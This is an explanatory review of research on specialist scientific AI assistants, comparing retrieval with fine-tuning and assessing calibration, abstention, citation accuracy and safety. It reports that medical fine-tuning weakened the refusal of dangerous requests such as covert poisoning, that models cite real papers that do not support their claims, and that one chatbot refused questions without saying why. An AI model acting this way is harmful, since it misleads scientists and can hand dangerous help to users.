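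On PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, Llama 2 7B scored 58.8% with retrieval and no further training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 71.6%, and RAFT to 73.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to answer this kind of question, and RAFT's special examples added only 1.7 points. Without the written reasoning, RAFT scored 68.3%, lower than ordinary fine-tuning.

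RAFT helped much more on a test of writing code that calls machine-learning models from an online collection. Adding retrieved documents lowered the score of the model with ordinary fine-tuning from 61.1% closed-book to 42.6%, while RAFT scored 74.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning gives a model too little practice at extracting information from documents.

#### TriageRAG

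RAFT needs questions and good answers, which a small field may not have. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *TriageRAG*, published in October, had the model write its own questions from a library. For each question, the model then makes four attempts without documents and four with the five passages that a search returns. The software sorts the questions into four groups:

- **Known:** the model usually answers correctly without documents.
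- **Solved:** it needs the passages, and usually uses them correctly.
- **Context failure:** the passages contain the answer, but the model often gets it wrong.
- **Retrieval failure:** the search did not find the answer.

The recipe gives most weight to context failures, from which the model learns to read more carefully. About a fifth of the examples are retrieval failures, in which the model has to give the right answer even though the passages don't contain it. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average accuracy in percent. SimRAG, an earlier method, discards questions whose source passage the search can't find.

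| Version of Qwen3-4B | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, closed-book | 52.3 | 87.4 | 68.0 |
| Starting model, with retrieval | 61.7 | 85.3 | 63.6 |
| SimRAG, with retrieval | 63.7 | 85.7 | 61.8 |
| Random choice of questions, with retrieval | 64.2 | 87.5 | 67.6 |
| TriageRAG, with retrieval | 64.8 | 87.6 | 68.2 |

TriageRAG beat SimRAG by 1.2 points in medicine, 1.9 in science and 6.4 in computer science. Most of this advantage came from training examples in which the search had missed the passage containing the answer. When Varshney and Yadav added the missing passage to those examples, the computer-science score fell from 68.2% to 61.9%, about the same as SimRAG's. A model whose training passages always contain the answer seems to learn to rely on whatever the search returns.

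The sorting itself helped much less. A random selection of questions, which also includes many failed searches, scored within 0.7 points of TriageRAG in all three fields. The benefit was clearer with the larger Qwen3-8B, where sorting added about 2 points in computer science.

In science and computer science, the trained model with retrieval scored almost exactly the same as the untrained model without documents. The libraries for these subjects were small, with fewer than 11,000 passages each, and retrieval from them had made the untrained model worse. These results suggest that a laboratory in this position could save the cost of training by switching retrieval off, or could build a better library first.

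#### DKL

Another way to deal with failed searches is to put the library's contents into the weights as well. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, from IBM, did this with a form of merging. They trained a LoRA adapter on the base model, using the documents and a modest number of generated questions, and then added the changes to the version that follows instructions:

θ = θ_instruct + αΔθ

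where Δθ is what the adapter learned and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to keep. The instruction training stays intact, so nobody has to repeat it. During training, the team also gave the base model the other version's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. This makes the adapter fit better when it moves to the new model.

The team tested Mistral-7B on an IBM technical manual and on ten general articles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

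| Test condition | Technical manual | General articles |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 53.7 → 73.8 | 17.6 → 25.8 |
| With retrieval, all questions | 71.8 → 86.6 | 50.4 → 54.6 |
| With retrieval, search succeeded | 86.3 → 92.1 | 82.3 → 83.9 |
| With retrieval, search failed | 54.2 → 79.3 | 14.7 → 21.8 |

The first two rows each compare training and retrieval fairly directly, using the same model, documents and questions for both. On the manual, the difference between training alone (73.8%) and retrieval alone (71.8%) was within the margin of error. On the articles, retrieval scored much higher than training (50.4% against 25.8%). Mistral could already answer more than half of the questions about the manual, so training had more existing knowledge to build on there.

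Training and retrieval together did best on both. If the search succeeds for a share s of the questions, accuracy is

s × (accuracy when it succeeds) + (1 − s) × (accuracy when it fails)

The scores for the manual imply that s was only about 55%. About 11 of the 15 points that training added to retrieval therefore came from questions where the search failed. Better search could have produced much of this gain without any training. If the search had succeeded 90% of the time, and accuracy after successful and failed searches had stayed the same, the untrained model would have scored about 83%.

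With Llama 3.1 8B and retrieval, DKL scored 80.2% on the manual, while PA-RAG, a method that trains on more generated questions and answers, scored 82.8%. But PA-RAG and RAFT both made Mistral worse on the general articles. Bhushan and colleagues found that the generated questions covered some topics more than others, and the models tended to answer about the overrepresented topics even when the right passage was in the prompt. None of the texts were scientific papers, so it's uncertain how much a research library would benefit.

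### Cost, updates, sources and private data

Training costs most at the start, while retrieval adds a cost to every question. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) lists the main items, and from them a laboratory can estimate the number of questions at which the two cost the same:

Q = (C_training − C_library) / (k × n × p + c)

C_training is the cost of training, and C_library is the cost of preparing the library for search. For each question, k is the number of retrieved passages, n is the number of tokens in each passage, p is the price per token, and c is the cost of the search.

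If a GPU-hour costs $2 and a million prompt tokens cost $1, retrieving ten passages of 250 words adds about a third of a cent to each question. A training run of 160 GPU-hours would cost $320 and pay for itself after about 96,000 questions, ignoring the small costs of the library and the search. A run of 15,000 GPU-hours, like the continued pretraining of AstroSage 8B, would need 9 million questions, which a single research group is unlikely to ask. But an agent that searches repeatedly and costs $1 per question would cost more than the smaller run after only 320 questions.

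These sums leave out people's time, which could easily cost more than the computing. *T-RAG* (2024), which describes a system combining the two methods, points out that both need a lot of adjustment. Fine-tuning needs a carefully prepared dataset and suitable training settings. For retrieval, developers must choose how to split the documents and how to search them. The small adapters were quick to train, though. DKL needed about 7 minutes for the manual, and one round of TriageRAG's medical training took 80 minutes on two GPUs.

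Retrieval is easier to keep up to date, which matters most for information that changes often. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) gives pesticide registrations and pest alerts as examples. Many research tasks depend less on recent information. Radha and colleagues note that a specialist assistant that covers the older fusion literature broadly, but none of the latest results, could still help interpret an experiment or suggest a calculation.

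Retrieval also makes it easier to check where a claim came from, and RAFT helps further by training the model to quote its source. The newer combinations, DKL and TriageRAG, help the model answer correctly from its weights when a search fails, but the reader then has no passage that supports the answer. Varshney and Yadav also point out that their method trains the model to answer in this situation rather than say that it lacks the evidence. For research, a system should at least mark which answers the retrieved passages support.

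Private data can be used with either method, but the choice of model matters. If a laboratory uses a model hosted by another company, retrieval sends the relevant passages to that company with each question. Running an open-weight model on the laboratory's own computers avoids this and makes fine-tuning possible. For fusion, Radha and colleagues want a library to include reports on individual laser shots, target specifications and instrument calibrations. Many of these records need a lot of processing before a model can use them, but they can include failed experiments, which rarely appear in published papers.

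## Are specialist assistants reliable enough for research?

Specialist assistants are reliable enough to find papers and draft answers that a scientist will check, but not for work that nobody checks. Most tests report average accuracy, which is only one part of reliability. A reliable research assistant also:

- rarely makes serious errors, such as using the wrong equation
- is more confident when it is more likely to be right
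- admits when it doesn't know
- cites papers that support its claims
- gives the same answer when someone rewords the question

Two assistants that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly have the same 90% accuracy, but one that says it can't answer the other ten is much more useful than one that makes up convincing answers to them.

### How errors add up

The probabilities of success multiply across the steps of a task, just as they do when a search must find every relevant passage. With 90% accuracy per step and independent errors, an assistant completes a ten-step task correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To get the whole task right 90% of the time, it needs 98.95% accuracy per step, or about one error in 95 steps instead of one in ten.

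Checking each step helps a lot. If a scientist catches and corrects 80% of the errors at each step, the error rate per step falls from 10% to 2%, and the chance of a correct result rises to 82%. This works only if the scientist can recognise the errors. On numerical questions in the fusion study, judges found critical errors in more than half of every model's answers, so accuracy on some kinds of work starts far below 90%.

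### Scientists judging answers in their own field

The cuprate study is one of the most demanding tests run by working scientists. Nine experts graded the six systems' answers as good, OK or bad. All six gave satisfactory answers to a simple factual question about the doping level at which one cuprate's electronic structure changes. They did much worse on questions that required expert judgement, such as which experiments matter most.

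The curated library alone doesn't explain why NotebookLM got the best grades. Guo and colleagues gave their own system the same papers, but its answers were not measurably more complete than those of any of the four assistants with web search. Judging by the p-values, three of those four seem to have outscored it on supporting evidence.

NotebookLM also made errors that a newcomer would probably miss. When asked about the symmetry of electron pairing in cuprates, it correctly described the dominant view but cited neutron scattering as evidence. Neutron scattering doesn't probe pairing symmetry, and none of the references in the answer mentioned it. Two of those references were not about cuprates. Guo and colleagues found that the systems often presented speculation as consensus in an authoritative tone. They concluded that the systems were unsuitable for serious scholarly use without expert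 oversight. Some of the experts have since noticed better text from newer models.

In *From Queries to Criteria*, Hyk, McCormick and colleagues (2025) let astronomers ask a chatbot their own questions for four weeks in 2024, through the internal messaging system of the Space Telescope Science Institute. For each question, the chatbot searched 300,000 astrophysics papers and gave GPT-4o the abstracts and conclusions of the five best matches. Thirty-five astronomers sent 368 queries and could rate the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table shows the percentages of answers rated mostly thumbs-up and mostly thumbs-down. The rest had no ratings or a tie.

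| Type of question | Share of queries | Mostly thumbs-up | Mostly thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific facts | 33% | 31% | 28% |
| Summaries and reasoning across papers | 21% | 39% | 25% |
| Finding papers on a topic | 14% | 8% | 49% |
| Broad descriptions | 13% | 52% | 6% |
| Attempts to trick the chatbot | 7% | 27% | 27% |

The chatbot did worst at finding papers, which its developers had not designed it to do. Searches for a specific paper or author, which made up 2% of the queries, went even worse than searches by topic, with 56% of the answers rated mostly thumbs-down and none mostly thumbs-up. Its factual answers got almost as many bad ratings as good ones. Nine of the 11 astronomers interviewed had asked about things they already knew, so they could easily spot a wrong fact. Broad descriptions are harder to fault, which may partly explain why they were rated better.

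The chatbot's answers also depended on wording. One user asked for the typical radius of a "10¹⁵ solar mass cluster", which any astronomer would have understood as a cluster of galaxies, but the chatbot did not answer until the question was more explicit. Users rephrased a question in 22 cases, and 73% of the first answers that were rated got a thumbs-down.

Several astronomers complained that the chatbot sounded as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. It also refused many questions without saying why, so they couldn't tell whether a question was off-topic or the library lacked the answer. They would probably have accepted a refusal with a reason. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), most experts preferred a system that admitted its limits to one that attempted an unreliable answer.

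### Does field training make a model overconfident?

Both of those studies tested retrieval. The evidence on how fine-tuning affects reliability comes mostly from medicine.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort N answers into groups by confidence and calculate

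ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 75 are right, its ECE is 15 percentage points.

Calibration tends to be good after pretraining but can get worse with later training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that even small models were well calibrated before instruction training, which could then break their calibration. Training for a specific field can worsen calibration further. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a medical version of the same model. On both of their tests, the medical version was more overconfident and no more accurate.

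In one test, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general-purpose model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference within the margin of error. In the other, they had to decide whether a term in a health record was jargon. The general-purpose model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%. In 367 of the 368 items that only the medical model got wrong, it called an ordinary term jargon.

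The medical model had retained its knowledge of the terms. Keng and Sun measured how much each internal component contributed to the answers and found that the most accurate components were largely the same in both models. Fine-tuning had given too much weight to a few components that favour the answer "jargon". Reducing their weight closed the gap with the general-purpose model, without retraining the rest.

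This result comes from only one pair of models, and other evidence suggests the opposite. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found that medical models were better calibrated than general-purpose ones on a test of medical facts. However, it compared groups of models, so the medical training may not be the cause.

Calibration can also improve if developers train for it. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence cut its expected calibration error by 57 points on new questions from the same fields. It also improved calibration on medical and legal questions, which were not part of the training. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to make a model overconfident, but few developers of specialist models seem to measure overconfidence.

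### Admitting ignorance

Most benchmarks give developers little reason to teach a model to say "I don't know". As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, they usually give that answer zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability p of being right should answer only if

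p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 0, it should always guess. With c = 3, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning generally made models better at declining unanswerable questions, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made them worse. The chemistry model ether0 was trained with that kind of reinforcement learning, and in chemistry a plausible but wrong answer could waste days of laboratory work. The benchmark did not test chemistry specialists, so it does not show that ether0 has this problem, but the risk is worth checking.

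Specialist medical assistants vary widely in reliability. In *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test based on long medical dialogues, MedGemma 27B was good at declining questions that the records couldn't answer, but Lingshu 32B failed at this.

### Safety after fine-tuning

General-purpose models are usually trained to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning them for a field can weaken this training. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 risky medical queries on subjects such as covert poisoning and overdoses. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of them. Three medical models built on Llama 3.1 8B did so for 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%, with the highest rate coming from UltraMedical, the model that Keng and Sun tested. Among closed models, the rate was 0.2% for GPT-5.3 and 4.1% for GPT-5.5.

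The large differences between the three medical models suggest that the training recipe matters more than the field. Results also depend on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was safer than its starting model, while three other medical models were less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test, medical fine-tuning lowered the safety scores of Qwen3 8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and Qwen3 32B from 6.40 to 4.85. But *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found almost no difference in overall risk between three medical models and three general-purpose ones. The medical models mentioned high-risk drugs or doses less often, for example, but some made more overconfident claims.

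Adding safety examples to the training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) tested this approach on models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the two models that had started with safety training, adding the examples raised the rate of harmful responses by almost 10 points on average. A laboratory should therefore repeat its safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, especially in fields such as toxicology or synthetic chemistry.

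### Real papers that don't support the claim

Assistants that can search now rarely invent papers, but they often cite real ones that don't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations from three open-weight models that could search biomedical databases. Of these, 0.7% pointed to papers or records that did not exist. A language-model judge used the titles and abstracts of the real sources to assess them, and found that 15.9% did not support the claim. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of an mRNA vaccine but linked to an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

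The first judge found that 15.9% of citations didn't support their claims and that 47% gave only partial support. A second judge, from another company, put the rate of unsupported claims at 10.6%. Non-experts who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the judges did, so the true rate is uncertain. But even 10.6% is a problem for a long answer. If errors are independent, an answer with ten citations has a 67% chance of containing at least one that doesn't support its claim, and an 82% chance at the first judge's rate.

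Other studies report rates from 6% to about 30%, although they measure slightly different things:

| System | What the study measured | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | Statements in medical answers | about 30% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Citations in research reports | 22% |
| Three open-weight agents | Citations in biomedical answers | 10.6–15.9% |
| Claude with search | Citations in research reports | 6% |

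The GPT-4o figure comes from *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI Deep Research and Claude.

Asking an assistant to revise a report can make its citations worse. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), after Perplexity's Sonar research agent reviewed and rewrote its own reports, 68% of the rewritten reports had no citations left. A scientist who has checked a first draft therefore also needs to check the revision.

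#### What automatic checking can do

The obvious way to check a citation automatically is to ask a language model whether the claim matches the cited paper. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CiteGuard*, using GPT-4o on citations from computer-science papers. GPT-4o never accepted a wrong citation, but it accepted only 16–17% of the right ones when it saw the abstract and 36–38% when it saw the full text. It often rejected right citations because the claim and the paper used slightly different terms.

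Suppose an assistant writes 100 citations and 16 are wrong. If GPT-4o accepts 38% of the 84 correct ones and none of the wrong ones, it approves 32 and flags 68. The scientist can skip checking the 32 approved citations, but 52 of the 68 flagged ones are also correct. The saving also depends on the wrong citations being as easy to spot as those in the test.

CiteGuard takes a sentence with its citation removed and tries to find the paper that belongs there. It can search titles, abstracts and the text of papers, and read the sentences around the claim before it chooses. If CiteGuard picks a different paper from the one cited, the scientist knows to look more closely at the citation.

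On 130 excerpts from computer-science papers, CiteGuard found the original citation 68.1% of the time with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 69.2% for people. With GPT-4o, CiteGuard scored 45.1% and CiteAgent, an earlier tool, scored 35.4%. Searching the full text was the most useful addition. Each check with DeepSeek-R1 cost about half a cent.

However, CiteGuard scored only 28% on 20 biomedical excerpts, using a third model, Kimi-K2. It also looks for the best paper to cite, so it doesn't directly test whether the paper already cited supports the sentence. A mismatch doesn't prove that a citation is wrong, since several papers may support the same claim. CiteGuard is therefore better suited to flagging citations for a scientist to check than to replacing that check.

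### What benchmark scores leave out

A model may have seen a benchmark's answers in training. *OpenBioRQ* avoids this by using research questions that nobody has answered yet. Jeong grades each answer with a checklist of facts to mention, uncertainties to admit and claims to avoid. Six open-weight models scored between 89.9% and 93.8% on the medical exam questions in MedQA, but solved only 3.5% to 26.6% of the hardest open questions. Three of the six had helped define that hardest set, which includes only questions they all failed, so the selection partly explains their scores. But the other three also ranged from 3.5% to 26.1%. A high exam score is therefore a weak predictor of how a model will handle an unsolved problem.

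The same test shows that a single score can be unstable. GLM-5.1 failed all 657 of these questions in the run that Jeong used to select them, but solved 26.6% of them in another run with a different randomness setting.

Another problem with multiple-choice tests is that the options give hints. A model that can rule out three of five options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A scientist asking an open question has no list of options to give the model. Hyk and colleagues argue that closed-form questions cover only some of the factual queries that astronomers ask, and don't test any of the other qualities they look for in an answer, such as suitable caveats.

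Open-ended answers need a judge, and a language-model judge can reward style, as when the German medical models began to sound expert before their medical knowledge improved. Clear criteria and expert reference answers both help. When Jeong replaced general quality ratings with a fixed checklist for each question, the correlation between different judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. For the chatbot, astronomers wrote answers to 40 of the queries, and GPT-4o mini scored how closely the chatbot's answers matched theirs. Those scores correlated at 0.82 with users' ratings.

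People also tend to agree with such judges. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators called 97.5% of a judge's decisions reasonable, though they had seen its explanations first, which may have swayed them. Simple software errors can also distort results. Paramkusham's program at first missed refusals that used a curly apostrophe, as in "can’t", which made one model look several times more dangerous than it was.

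The biggest gap is between answering questions and doing research. A researcher has to decide which question to ask, which evidence to trust and what to do when results conflict. Even tests that come closer to this kind of work are hard for current systems. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), every model got the same 53 questions wrong. In *OpenBioRQ*, two of the three agents made no real attempt at more than 60% of one set of open questions, and usually gave up without searching.

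### When is a fallible assistant worth using?

An assistant doesn't have to be reliable if its mistakes are cheap to catch. Suppose a task takes a scientist T minutes alone, checking the assistant's answer takes c minutes, and the answer is right with probability p. If it is wrong, the scientist does the task from scratch. The expected time with the assistant is c + (1 − p)T, so it saves time if

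c < pT

The astronomers who wrote reference answers took about 30 minutes per question. If an assistant is right 70% of the time, it saves time as long as checking an answer takes less than 21 minutes. A suggested paper takes a minute or two to check, so an assistant that is often wrong can still be useful for finding literature. Checking a long derivation can take as long as doing it, in which case even an accurate assistant saves little time.

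The formula assumes that the scientist catches every error, which is more realistic for experts than for newcomers. A student who asks about pairing symmetry may have no reason to doubt the sentence about neutron scattering. Confident errors and unsupported citations also slow down checking, so better calibration and citations can save time even if accuracy stays the same.

None of these studies measured how much time an assistant saved. The astronomers' impressions were mixed. One wanted "a quicker start" on a new literature, another enjoyed discovering unfamiliar papers, and a third used the chatbot very little after realising that it wasn't saving any work. A proper test would time scientists on the same tasks with and without an assistant, including the time they spend checking its answers.
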